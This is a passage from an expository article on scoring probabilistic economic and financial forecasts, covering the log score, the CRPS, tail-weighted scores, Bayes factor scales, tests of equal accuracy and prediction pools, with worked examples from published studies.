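On point forecast error, the small model looks far better at a one-year horizon when the pandemic is included, but the large model is better at every horizon when it is excluded. The pandemic also accounts for most of the large model's poor log scores for unemployment. One month ahead, the small model's log score was higher by an average of 2.41 nats, or about 580 nats over the 20 years. The rankings for inflation, which stayed fairly stable in the first months of the pandemic, changed little.

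The method the paper is named after reduces the influence of the data on the posterior, so outliers and other violations of the model's assumptions do less damage. Applied strongly to the small model, it cut the one-month error for unemployment by 13 percent but lowered the log score by 6.9 nats per month. According to the paper, the method changes the width of the forecasts as well as their centre, and the log score depends on both.

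Other studies find that a model's lead grew abruptly in crises. In *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (2023), a VAR with a flexible shock distribution beats one with normal shocks from 1977 to 2022, largely because of the financial crisis and the pandemic. *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020) compares a VAR built from regression trees with a linear one on nowcasts, which are estimates of GDP growth in the current quarter. The tree model's cumulative lead grew gradually until 2019 and then usually jumped in 2020. The exception was French nowcasts made in the first month of each quarter, where the lead jumped in the first quarter of 2020 and fell in the second.

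Researchers deal with these months in several ways. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* plots the cumulative log scores for 2020 and 2021 separately. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024), which compares point forecasts, ends its main evaluation in December 2019. An appendix covers 2020 to 2022 but omits forecasts made from March to June 2020, which the paper says is purely for simplicity. The paper also warns that its neural-network models were trained on data that included the pandemic, which makes their results for 2020 to 2022 harder to interpret.

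*Coarsened Bayesian VARs* reports the total with and without the extreme months, which is more informative than reporting only one. If the two totals favor different models, the choice between them depends on whether another such shock is a serious possibility.

### Near misses

Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for inflation rounded to a whole percent, and inflation turns out to be 3 percent. Both gave 3 percent a probability of 0.1, but one put the remaining 0.9 on 2 percent and the other put it on −4 percent. Their log scores are identical (ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3), although the first forecast would have been more useful to almost anyone planning for inflation.

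The CRPS does distinguish between them. Another way to write it, with higher values better, is

$$\text{CRPS}=\tfrac12E|X-X'|-E|X-y|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is the outcome. The last term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the first one offsets it for forecasts that admit their uncertainty. The forecaster who favored 2 percent scores −0.81 and the one who favored −4 percent scores −5.67.

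The distance is measured in the units of the outcome and enters the score without a logarithm, which also limits the effect of outliers. The table uses the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 2.

| Outcome | Candidate's lead in log score (nats) | Candidate's lead in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 2 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −5.31 | −0.53 |
| 6 | −12.81 | −0.56 |
| 10 | −36.81 | −0.56 |

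Under the CRPS, the candidate's loss never exceeds 0.56, however extreme the outcome. Its expected gain over 40 ordinary periods is 3.7, so an outcome of 6 reduces that gain by only 15 percent. But the CRPS adds almost no penalty when the candidate's forecast makes an outcome of 6 a one-in-500-million event rather than merely a rare one.

Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2020) use the CRPS in *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors*. They note that some researchers prefer it to the log score because it does more to reward probability placed close to the outcome and is less sensitive to outlying outcomes. They took the point forecasts of the Survey of Professional Forecasters as given and set the width of the forecast distribution using either stochastic volatility or a constant variance estimated from the latest 60 quarters. Stochastic volatility improved the CRPS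 by 3 to 9 percent for GDP growth and 7 to 14 percent for a short-term interest rate.

Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025), in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, chose the CRPS for essentially the same reasons, citing Clark and colleagues. They used it to compare VARs whose coefficients change over time, on US data from 1980 to 2013. A version in which a few common factors drive all the coefficients generally scored better than the standard one, particularly for forecasts four to eight quarters ahead.

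A weakness of the CRPS is that score differences grow with the scale of the outcome. A forecaster who states twice the true standard deviation loses an expected 0.318 nats under the log score, whatever the true value. Under the CRPS, she loses an expected 0.09 if the true standard deviation is 1 and 0.9 if it is 10. An average CRPS therefore gives more weight to volatile periods, even though it limits the effect of any one surprising outcome. Real World Data Science's *Choosing the right forecast* (2023) describes a scaled version of the CRPS that removes this dependence while keeping many of its other advantages.

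The two scores can rank the same pair of forecasts in opposite orders. Suppose inflation is 3 percent, and both forecasts are normal.

| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2.5 | 0.1 | −11.12 | −0.44 |
| Wide | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.74 | −0.66 |

The narrow forecast's mean was closer to the outcome, and the CRPS favors that forecast. The log score favors the wide forecast by 9.4 nats, because the outcome is five standard deviations from the narrow forecast's mean. Which ranking is better depends on what the forecast was for. Somebody who acted on the central figure would have lost less with the narrow forecast, but its stated range would have badly misled anyone who relied on it.

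Such disagreements also occur in practice, though not very often. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) scored four models of US GDP growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011, for the current quarter and four quarters ahead. CRPS and the log score agreed on the best model in all four comparisons, and their full rankings differed only for current-quarter GDP growth. In that comparison, a simple autoregression with constant volatility had a better CRPS than a VAR with changing coefficients and volatility (−0.330 against −0.359), but the VAR had a better log score (−0.997 against −1.044). The VAR's lead in log score totals about 5 nats over the 106 quarters. Lerch and colleagues used fitted normal distributions for the log score, which may have affected such a small gap.

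In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten raised a different objection to the log score. He called it hypersensitive, because tiny differences between very small probabilities can change it enormously. Suppose an event has a true probability of one in 1,000. Relative to forecasting that probability, a forecaster who says one in a million has an expected loss of 0.006 nats, and one who says zero has an infinite expected loss, although the two forecasts differ by only a millionth. Under Brier's squared-error rule, both lose about the same tiny amount. Selten preferred that rule partly for this reason. Defenders of the log score can answer that "one in a million" and "never" are very different claims to anyone who has to bet on them.

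José Bernardo's 1979 paper contains the best-known defence of locality. He considered a scientist who only wants to report what she has learned about an unknown quantity. He argued that once the true value is known, her score should depend only on the probability she gave it, not on how she divided the rest among false values. This condition, together with the requirement that the score reward honest reporting, leads to the logarithmic score. The argument is strong for scientific inference, where being close to the truth has no value in itself, but weaker for inflation forecasts, because a central bank that prepared for 2 percent will do better at 3 percent than one that prepared for −4 percent.

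Krüger and colleagues conclude that the choice between a local score and one sensitive to distance is ultimately subjective. The choice matters in economics because the models are all likely to be wrong and evaluation samples are usually short, and either condition can make two proper scores disagree.

### Scoring only the extreme outcomes

Scoring forecasts only on crises fails even for a user who cares mostly about crises. Lerch and colleagues show why with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. For each outcome, they draw a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, then draw the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$ and announces the true distribution. The unconditional forecaster always announces a standard normal, which is the long-run distribution of the outcomes. The extremist knows $\mu$ but announces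 the true distribution with 2.5 added to its mean.

| Forecaster | Average log score, all outcomes | Average log score, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −1.22 | −2.30 |
| Unconditional | −1.42 | −3.03 |
| Extremist | −5.90 | −1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all outcomes, but she beats the perfect forecaster by 0.42 nats per outcome on the highest 5 percent, because she always predicts high values and so is close whenever one occurs. The CRPS produces the same reversal. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They note that economists who correctly predicted the 2008 financial crisis received much attention afterwards and gained a reputation for superior forecasting.

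The mathematics is simple. Selecting outcomes amounts to multiplying the score by a weight $w(y)$, which is 1 for the selected outcomes and 0 for the others. If the true density is $g$, the forecast with the best expected score is then

$$f(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}.$$

When the log score counts only outcomes in a selected region, the forecast with the highest expected score is the true density restricted to that region and rescaled to integrate to one. If only the top 5 percent of outcomes count, a forecaster who reports this density, which treats an extreme outcome as certain, scores ln 20, or 3.0 nats, higher on each of them than a forecaster who reports the true density.

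The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. If $\mu$ explained nearly all of the variation, the perfect forecaster would know when a high value was coming and would win even on the extreme outcomes. Macroeconomic shocks are much less predictable, and the US data show the same reversal. Lerch and colleagues selected the roughly 10 percent of quarters in which GDP grew by less than 0.1 percent. An autoregression with changing coefficients and volatility beat the constant version by 0.21 nats per quarter over all quarters, but lost by 0.39 on the weak ones. When they selected quarters of high inflation, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense.

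*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, leading the manager to ask whether the forecast was good enough. If the manager reviews only such days, the forecasts will look too low even if they were perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who expects this kind of review has a reason to exaggerate demand.

Dropping the extreme outcomes creates the opposite incentive. Suppose the truth is a standard normal and a researcher drops every outcome more than two standard deviations from the mean. The best-scoring forecast is then a normal distribution cut off at two standard deviations. It beats the truth by 0.047 nats on each remaining outcome because it gives the dropped outcomes zero probability. An evaluation that leaves out the pandemic favors forecasters with thin tails in the same way. Lerch and colleagues note that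 selecting periods by the forecast instead of the outcome causes no such bias. For example, a researcher can separately score the quarters for which a model had forecast high volatility. Omitting forecasts made from March to June 2020 is selection by forecast date, but somebody would choose those four months only with hindsight about the outcomes.

### Scores that emphasize the tails

A user who cares most about extreme outcomes can score every period with a rule that gives the tail more weight and is still proper. Cees Diks, Valentyn Panchenko and Dick van Dijk proposed such a rule in 2011, the censored likelihood score. With higher values better, it is

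$$\text{CSL}=w(y)\ln f(y)+\big(1-w(y)\big)\ln\left(1-\int w(z)f(z)\,dz\right),$$

where $f$ is the predictive density and the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. If $w$ is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, an outcome above the threshold gets the ordinary log score. For any other outcome, the score is the log of the probability that the forecaster gave to being below the threshold, and the shape of her density there makes no difference. A forecaster who exaggerates the tail pays for it in every ordinary period.

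With a threshold of 2, the earlier candidate forecast, with a standard deviation of 1, gives a probability of 0.977 to outcomes below the threshold. The benchmark, with a standard deviation of 2, gives 0.841, so the candidate gains 0.15 nats in each period with an outcome below the threshold. If the outcome is 3, the candidate loses 2.7 nats. When the candidate is true, its expected lead is 0.11 nats per period, compared with 0.318 under the ordinary log score. The true forecast still leads on average, but it takes about three times as many periods to build up the same lead.

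In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the censored likelihood score restores the correct ranking of the forecasters. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the perfect forecaster scores −0.164, the unconditional forecaster −0.204 and the extremist −2.205.

Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan applied the same idea to the CRPS in 2011:

$$\text{twCRPS}=-\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

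The score stays proper because its weight depends on the threshold $z$ and not on the outcome. For the US data on weak growth, the autoregression with changing coefficients and volatility again ranks first for the current quarter, at −0.052 against −0.062 for the constant version.

With a hard threshold, two forecasts that agree beyond it get the same score, even if one is badly wrong elsewhere. Lerch and colleagues suggest weights that rise smoothly instead. They also warn against computing the censored likelihood score from a fitted normal distribution, because the resulting score is no longer proper.

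More seriously, an evaluation sample may contain no outcomes in the tail. A tail-weighted score then depends only on how much probability each forecaster gave to the tail, and it favors the one who gave less. Suppose the true chance of a crisis is 1 percent per quarter, and one forecaster says 1 percent while another says 0.1 percent. The chance that 100 quarters contain no crisis is 37 percent, and then the forecaster who understated the risk finishes 0.9 nats ahead. In simulations with heavy-tailed outcomes, Lerch and colleagues found that as they moved the threshold further out, weighted scores increasingly favored a normal forecast over a better one with a heavier tail. They conclude that weighted scores have little advantage over ordinary ones for telling forecasts apart.

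### Calibration in the tails

A weighted score compares forecasters, but it doesn't show whether any of them describes the tail correctly. An ordinary PIT histogram doesn't show much about this either, because with ten bars, everything above the forecast's 90th percentile falls into one bar. A forecast can have the right number of outcomes in that bar and still badly misjudge how far out they lie.

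Allen, Koh, Segers and Ziegel developed a check for this purpose in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), and applied it to forecasts of rainfall in Europe. It combines two comparisons for a high threshold $t$. The number of outcomes above $t$ should match the sum of the probabilities that the forecaster gave to exceeding it. Among the outcomes that did exceed it, the values

$$\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

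should be uniformly distributed. Each of these values is a PIT for the part of the forecast beyond the threshold.

This check selects outcomes by their size, but a forecaster can't pass it by exaggerating the chance of extreme outcomes, because the first comparison covers every period. The extremist in the simulation gives an average probability of about 80 percent to outcomes above the 95th percentile, but only 5 percent of outcomes are that high. Quarterly economic data again have too few extreme outcomes to judge the shape of the tail, since a hundred quarters contain only about five above the 95th percentile.

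### Forecasts for a particular decision

Even complete density forecasts are usually used to make decisions, and the forecast with the best log score may not lead to the best decision. Suppose a bank sets its reserves before it learns its loss, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each unit of unused reserves costs 1, and each unit of shortfall costs 19. The reserve with the lowest expected cost is the 95th percentile of the loss, since 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. The bank can choose between two incorrect forecasts.

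| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected log-score loss against the truth | Reserve (95th percentile) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 0.8 | 0.058 | 1.32 | 2.20 |
| Shifted | −0.66 | 1.4 | 0.202 | 1.64 | 2.06 |

The narrow forecast's expected log score is 0.144 nats per period higher than the shifted forecast's. After 40 periods its expected LPBF is 5.8, which corresponds to posterior odds of about 300 to 1 if the prior odds are even. Yet the bank's expected cost is 6 percent higher if it uses the narrow forecast, because the shifted forecast happens to have the right 95th percentile.

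The bank could avoid the mistake by scoring the forecasts with its own costs. Lerch and colleagues point out that any utility function gives a proper scoring rule, in which a forecast's score is the utility the user gets by taking the best action according to that forecast. They add that every rational user would prefer an ideal forecast to any other based on the same information. The log score and the bank's costs therefore conflict only because neither forecast is the true distribution.

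Rubén Loaiza-Maya, Gael Martin and David Frazier extended this idea from choosing forecasts to estimating them in *Focused Bayesian prediction* (2021). They start with a prior over a class of predictive models and update it with

$$\text{posterior}\;\propto\;\text{prior}\times e^{\text{total score}},$$

where the score is whichever one matters to the user. With the log score, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With another score, the posterior concentrates, in large samples and under regularity conditions, on the model in the class that does best by that score. In their simulations and empirical examples, it often forecast more accurately by the chosen measure than conventional Bayesian methods did.

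The method has the same scaling problem as the weights of Lavine and colleagues. Stating a bank's costs in cents instead of dollars would make the weights move 100 times as fast, whereas log scores have a natural scale. The gains also depend on the model being wrong, since with a correct model ordinary updating would lead to the best decisions for every user in large samples. A forecast tuned to one decision may also be poor for another. The shifted forecast is ideal for setting the bank's reserves, but its median is 0.66 too low, so it would be a bad guide to the typical loss.

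## How much evidence a score difference gives

A forecaster who has chosen the right score for her purpose still has to decide how large a lead must be before she trusts it. Statisticians either convert the total lead into odds or compare the average lead with how much it varies from period to period, and the two methods often give different answers.

### The Kass–Raftery scale

The usual translation of Bayes factors into words comes from Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, who adapted an older scale by the statistician Harold Jeffreys. In rounded natural logarithms it reads:

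| LPBF (nats) | Bayes factor | Probability of the candidate, starting from even odds | Evidence for the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 50% to 75% | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 20 | 75% to 95% | Positive |
| 3 to 5 | 20 to 150 | 95% to 99.3% | Strong |
| Above 5 | Above 150 | Above 99.3% | Very strong |

A negative total favors the benchmark, and the same cut-offs apply to its absolute value. Many papers print twice the logarithm. Raftery (1996) recommends this in *Approximate Bayes factors* because it puts the number on the same scale as a likelihood ratio statistic. The cut-offs are then about 2, 6 and 10, so a reader has to check which version a table uses.

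The labels are conventions. Egidi and Ntzoufras (2026), in *Stochastic Bayes factors*, give another common scale with cut-offs at 3, 10, 30 and 100, and criticize such scales as subjective. A Bayes factor of 15 is "positive" on the first scale and "strong" on this one.

Ku, Bloomfield and Kohn (2018), in *A flexible observed factor model with separate dynamics for the factor volatilities*, used the Kass–Raftery scale to compare two models of monthly returns on ten US industry portfolios. Both models explain the returns by three market-wide factors. In the new model, each factor's volatility changes at its own pace, while the older one uses a single persistence parameter for all three. Over the 36 months from 2006 to 2008, the new model's LPBF was 14.94, or odds of about 3 million to one, which is far into the "very strong" range. The scale gives verbal labels to the odds between two models.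 It is not a criterion for "statistical significance", as Ku and colleagues call it, because it doesn't measure how often chance alone would produce such a result.

Ku and colleagues extended their model so that the volatility of each industry's own shocks could also change. On the joint density of the ten returns, the original model beat the extended one by 42.0 nats. On the return of an equally weighted portfolio of the same ten industries, the extended model beat the original by 27.9 nats, largely because of October 2008. Both differences count as very strong evidence, but for opposite conclusions, so that label alone doesn't settle which model is better. The conflict suggests that neither model is true.

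The scale also doesn't account for variation in the total, which would have been different over another 36 months. Egidi and Ntzoufras therefore treat the Bayes factor as random. They simulate new data sets from each model, compute the Bayes factor for each data set, and check whether the observed value is typical of either model. This shows how much the Bayes factor would vary if one of the two models were true, but not how much it would vary if both were false.

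### Tests of equal accuracy

The main alternative is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It compares the average difference in scores with its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\overline{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences $d_t$ and $n$ is the number of forecasts. Bao and colleagues apply it to log scores, and Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini developed a version for weighted log scores.

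Suppose a candidate leads by an average of 0.1 nats over 40 forecasts, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 nats. The total lead is 4.0 nats, which is "strong" evidence with odds of 55 to 1. The standard error of the average is 0.8/√40 = 0.126, so the t-statistic is only 0.8. A researcher who requires a t-statistic of about 1.6 or 2 would conclude that the lead could easily be luck.

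The Bayes factor compares the hypothesis that the candidate is true with the hypothesis that the benchmark is true. The test's null hypothesis is instead that both forecasts are equally close to the truth on average, which is impossible if exactly one of them is true. Economic models are all false, so it is more relevant to test whether the lead would probably continue in a longer sample.

The methods would disagree less if one model were true. Suppose the candidate is true and the two forecasts are normal, with the same standard deviation and means that differ by $m$ standard deviations. Then $d_t$ has a mean of $m^2/2$ and a standard deviation of $m$. After $n$ forecasts the expected total is $nm^2/2$ and the t-statistic is around $\sqrt{n}\,m/2$, which is the square root of half the total. A total of 4.0 nats then corresponds to a t-statistic of about 1.4, and the threshold for "very strong"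 evidence corresponds to about 1.6. In the example above, an average lead of 0.1 would imply a standard deviation of 0.45. The actual standard deviation is 0.8, so the score differences are noisier than they would be if the candidate were true.

Estimating parameters adds another source of error, but Bao and colleagues show that this error doesn't affect the test in large samples if the forecaster estimates the parameters by maximizing the same log score she uses for evaluation. The expected score is flat at its maximum, so a small error in a parameter barely changes it. This argument fails if, for example, she estimates by the log score and evaluates by the CRPS.

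### Overlapping forecasts and nested models

The simple standard error is valid only if the differences are uncorrelated from one period to the next, and overlapping forecasts make them correlated. At a horizon of eight quarters, if the correlation between differences falls steadily from 7/8 for neighbouring quarters to zero for quarters eight apart, the variance of the average is about eight times as large as the simple formula gives. With 100 forecasts, an average lead of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the simple t-statistic is 2.5 and the corrected one is 0.9. Correcting the standard error requires estimating these correlations, and the estimates are unreliable in short samples. For example, the 49 eight-quarter forecasts of Pajor and colleagues contain only about six spans that don't overlap.

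The test can also be unreliable for nested models, where the benchmark is a special case of the candidate. Suppose the benchmark correctly fixes the mean of the outcomes at zero, while the candidate estimates it from past data with a vague prior. As data accumulate, the candidate's estimate approaches zero and the two forecasts converge. The score differences and their standard deviation shrink towards zero, so the t-statistic need not follow its usual distribution. A rolling estimation window avoids this because the candidate's estimation error never disappears, but the test then compares forecasts made with that particular window length.

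The LPBF still works in this case, but it favors the smaller model very slowly. If the outcomes have a known standard deviation of 1, the candidate's expected loss after $t$ periods is $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/t)$, and these losses add up to

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{T}{t_0}.$$

With 60 quarters of training and 100 of evaluation, the expected total log score difference is only 0.49 nats in favor of the true benchmark. If the extra parameter mattered, the candidate's lead would grow in proportion to the number of forecasts.

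Adding parameters to a model never lowers its maximized likelihood on the data used to fit it, but it can lower the model's score on new data. *Improving Asset Price Prediction When All Models are False* (Durham and Geweke, 2014) scored 42 models of daily S&P 500 returns over 4,596 days. One model that measures volatility from option prices scored 4.3 nats higher than a more flexible version of itself.

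### Many candidates against one benchmark

If a researcher tests 79 worthless but independent candidates at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one of them passes is 98 percent. Bao and colleagues had 79 candidates to compare with their GARCH benchmark. They tested the hypothesis that none of the candidates is better than the benchmark, with a method that Halbert White called a "reality check":

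1. Compute every candidate's average lead over the benchmark and note the largest.
2. Build many artificial samples by drawing blocks of consecutive days from the actual one.
3. In each artificial sample, recompute the average leads and subtract the original ones, so that no candidate has a true advantage. Note the largest again.
4. The p-value is the share of artificial samples in which the largest lead exceeds the actual one.

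The method uses blocks from the same days for all models, so it accounts for similar models having similar scores. It also allows some candidates to nest the benchmark, as long as at least one doesn't. White's version tends to be too cautious when the list includes very poor models, because it treats them as if they matched the benchmark. Peter Hansen's 2005 version largely removes their effect.

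For the S&P 500, both versions of the test gave a p-value of 0.007. For the NASDAQ index, White's gave 0.145 and Hansen's 0.097, and many researchers wouldn't call either significant. Yet the best NASDAQ model led the benchmark by 37 nats over 1,700 days, which corresponds to odds of more than 10 quadrillion to one. On the Kass–Raftery scale, anything above 5 nats is very strong evidence.

### The Bayes factor as a bet

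The Bayes factor does have an interpretation that needs no prior odds and takes chance into account. Suppose the benchmark is true, so that the next outcome really comes from its density $p_B$. The expected ratio of the candidate's density to the benchmark's is then

$$\int p_B(y)\,\frac{p_A(y)}{p_B(y)}\,dy=\int p_A(y)\,dy=1.$$

We can think of this ratio as the payoff of a fair bet. A gambler starts with \$1 and bets against the benchmark by following the candidate's forecasts. After each outcome, her money is multiplied by the ratio of the candidate's density to the benchmark's, so it equals the exponential of the running LPBF. In the five-quarter inflation example, she would have had \$2.20, \$4.70, \$1.20, \$2.60 and \$5.30. If the benchmark is true, every bet is fair, so her expected wealth stays at \$1.

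Now suppose she stops as soon as she has 20 dollars. Stopping doesn't change her expected wealth of 1 dollar. If she reaches 20 dollars with probability $P$, her expected wealth is at least $20P$, so $P$ can be at most 1/20. The same argument works for any target. Jean Ville proved this result in 1939.

If the benchmark is true, the probability that the LPBF ever reaches 3 nats (ln 20) is at most 1 in 20, and the probability that it ever reaches 5 nats is at most about 1 in 150. This gives the Kass–Raftery cut-offs a second meaning that doesn't depend on prior odds. The bounds still hold if a researcher checks the total every quarter and stops whenever she likes. If she instead repeated an ordinary 5 percent test every quarter, her chance of getting at least one false positive would rise well above 5 percent and eventually become almost certain.

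The identity also explains a result of Egidi and Ntzoufras. They prove that if the rival model is true, the average Bayes factor over data sets simulated from its prior doesn't go to zero as the data sets grow. By the argument above, this average is exactly 1 at every sample size. In large samples, most simulated factors are close to zero, and a few very large ones keep the average at 1.

The guarantee fails in several situations:

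- **The benchmark is false.** A large LPBF is then evidence against the benchmark but says little about the candidate. Suppose outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the benchmark states 0.5 and the candidate states 2. Both are badly wrong, but the candidate gains 0.49 nats per period on average and will usually pass 3 nats within a few periods.
- **The benchmark's form is right but its parameters are uncertain.** The probability of 1 in 20 is an average over the parameter values that the benchmark considered plausible at the start of the evaluation. For a particular value it can be higher, for example if the candidate happened to start with a better guess.
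- **The researcher chose the candidate after seeing the outcomes.** A bet on a known result isn't fair. If she picks the best of 79 candidates, she can correct for this by imagining that the gambler split her dollar equally between them. The best candidate then needs a Bayes factor of 20 × 79 = 1,580, or 7.4 nats.
- **The forecasts overlap.** The sum of log scores is not a log Bayes factor beyond one step ahead, and the gambler would have to place new bets before the old ones had paid out. Suppose the ratio is 2 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3, so its expected value is 1. If the same shock decides two such bets, the product is 4 or 0.25, and its expected value is 1.5. Scoring only every eighth forecast restores the guarantee for forecasts eight quarters ahead, but leaves five outcomes out of 40.

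The NASDAQ comparison shows why this guarantee and the reality check can lead to different conclusions. A lead of 37 nats easily exceeds 7.4, so the benchmark's stated densities were almost certainly not exactly right. But there is only moderate evidence that another model would also beat that benchmark over the next 1,700 days.

### The choice of benchmark

An LPBF only measures performance relative to a benchmark, so a poor benchmark makes every candidate look good. Suppose again that the true standard deviation is 1, and that two candidate forecasts have standard deviations of 1.25 and 2. We compute their expected LPBFs over 40 periods against two benchmarks.

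| Candidate's stated standard deviation | Against a benchmark that states 0.5 | Against a benchmark that states 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 30.5 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 19.5 | −12.7 |
| Difference between the candidates | 11.0 | 11.0 |

Both candidates have "very strong" support against the overconfident benchmark, but both lose to the correct one. The difference between the candidates is the same in both cases because the benchmark's score cancels.

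In economics, the benchmark is often an autoregression with constant volatility. For US unemployment, Kiss and colleagues found that stochastic volatility alone gained 79 nats over such a model. A new model that includes stochastic volatility would show that same gain even if its other features added nothing. A more informative benchmark is the best simple model that already has the well-known features, with its calibration checked separately.

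The choice of benchmark can greatly affect the size of a log Bayes factor. *Bayesian Model Comparison for Nonlinear State Space Models without Posterior Sampling* (Chan and Zhang, 2026) compares seven volatility models on 19,266 five-minute returns from 2025 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Four of the models beat a baseline with a single, gradually changing volatility process by 69 to 73 nats, but they beat a version of that baseline with heavy-tailed shocks by only 44 to 48. The four are within 4.3 nats of one another whichever baseline is used. These are full log Bayes factors, which include the early returns, but the arithmetic is the same for an LPBF.

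### How leads build and reverse

Chan and Zhang also followed the comparison through the year, using January and February as the training sample and computing each model's marginal likelihood at every month-end. The change in the log Bayes factor from one month-end to the next is the predictive log Bayes factor for that month.

The two models of most interest explain sudden bursts of volatility differently. The two-factor model adds a second volatility component with a half-life of 19 minutes. The jump model lets returns and volatility jump together, after which volatility takes about five hours to fall halfway back. The table shows the jump model's gains over the two-factor model.

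| Period in 2025 | Jump model's gain (nats) |
|---|---|
| January and February (training) | −1.0 |
| March | 2.0 |
| April | 6.8 |
| May | 1.9 |
| October | 13.6 |
| The other six months together | −27.6 |
| Whole year | −4.3 |

The US tariff shock came in April, and a threat of new tariffs on China followed in October. At the end of May, the jump model's LPBF was 10.7, or odds of about 44,000 to one in its favor. By the end of December it had fallen to −3.3, "strong" evidence for the two-factor model. A researcher who looked only at the final figure would miss that the jump model did better in turbulent months and worse in calm ones.

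The monthly gains vary so much that the final figure is of little use for predicting the next year. If we treat the ten gains as independent observations, the t-statistic is below 0.2 in absolute value, so a "strong" result can be almost pure noise as a guide to future performance.

The path is also evidence against both models. If the two-factor model were true, the chance of the jump model ever leading by 10.7 nats would be at most 1 in 44,000. The two-factor model gained its 27.6 nats in two stretches, June to September and November to December, so it gained at least 13.8 in one of them. If the jump model were true, the chance of that would be at most about one in a million for a stretch chosen in advance, and this limit is somewhat higher for one picked afterwards. Chan and Zhang note that the exercise is retrospective, because they subtracted the whole year's average return from the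 data.

A plot of the running LPBF would show how the candidate's lead built up. A steady rise means the candidate is slightly better most of the time, while a few large steps mean its lead depends on a few episodes. If the line rises and falls with market conditions, the choice between the models depends on which conditions the forecaster expects.

### Prediction pools

If each model is better at different times, a forecaster may do best by using both. A linear prediction pool is a weighted average of the models' predictive densities, with weights $w_i$ that are not negative and add up to one. Its total log score is

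$$\sum_t \ln\Big(\sum_i w_i\,p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},A_i)\Big).$$

Suppose model A gives the outcome a density of 0.4 in half of all quarters and 0.1 in the others, and model B does the reverse. Each has an average log score of −1.61. An equal-weight pool gives the outcome a density of 0.25 every quarter, so its average score is −1.39. This is higher than either model's by 0.22 nats per quarter, or 9 nats over 40 quarters. The pool scores higher because a fall in density lowers the log score more than an equal rise increases it.

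Geweke and Amisano's average of six models of stock returns was a pool of this kind. They call the pool with the highest historical log score the optimal pool, and its weights are easy to find because the score is concave in them. They also show that removing one model from the pool can reduce another model's weight from positive to zero.

Bayesian model averaging also produces a pool, but it weights each model by its posterior probability. With equal prior weights, the product of the pool's densities over time is the average of the models' own products. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the pool cannot beat the best single model over the whole sample. With $n$ models, its total log score is also at most $\ln n$ nats below the best model's. This protection is useful to someone who thinks one of the models is true, but the method rules out the gains that come from combining false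 ones.

Durham and Geweke compared these methods on their 42 models. Some models used only past daily returns, others used returns over five-minute intervals, and the rest used option prices. The table shows total log scores from 1992 to March 2010, relative to the weakest model.

| Forecast | Lead over the weakest model (nats) |
|---|---|
| Best model based on five-minute returns | 206.9 |
| Best model based on daily returns | 206.5 |
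| Bayesian model averaging | 203.7 |
| Equal weights on all 42 models | 231.0 |
| Equal weights on the three groups | 233.9 |
| Optimal pool, updated daily from past scores | 238.4 |

Bayesian model averaging finished 3.2 nats behind the best model, within the limit of ln 42 = 3.7. Its weights jumped from nearly all on one model to nearly all on another. They were mostly on option-price models in the 1990s and on five-minute models after 2001, except from late 2007 to late 2008, when they were on daily-return models. Durham and Geweke argue that these switches undermine the assumption that one of the models is true. A forecaster who always used the model with the best record so far would have finished nearly 40 nats behind the equal-weight pool.

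The optimal pool gave no weight to the best single model and 9 percent to the weakest, which assigned higher densities to some outcomes that the other models predicted poorly. The pool's lead of 31 nats over the best model would be overwhelming on the Kass–Raftery scale, but it is only 0.007 nats per day, which means the pool made the observed returns about 0.7 percent more probable on average. Whether that is worth the work of running 42 models depends on what the forecasts are for.

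Most of the improvement came from averaging itself, since the optimal weights gained only 7 nats over the equal-weight pool. The weights of the three groups did not settle until about 2001, after more than 2,000 daily forecasts. Someone with 60 or 100 quarterly outcomes has far less data for estimating weights, so equal weights are probably the safer choice.
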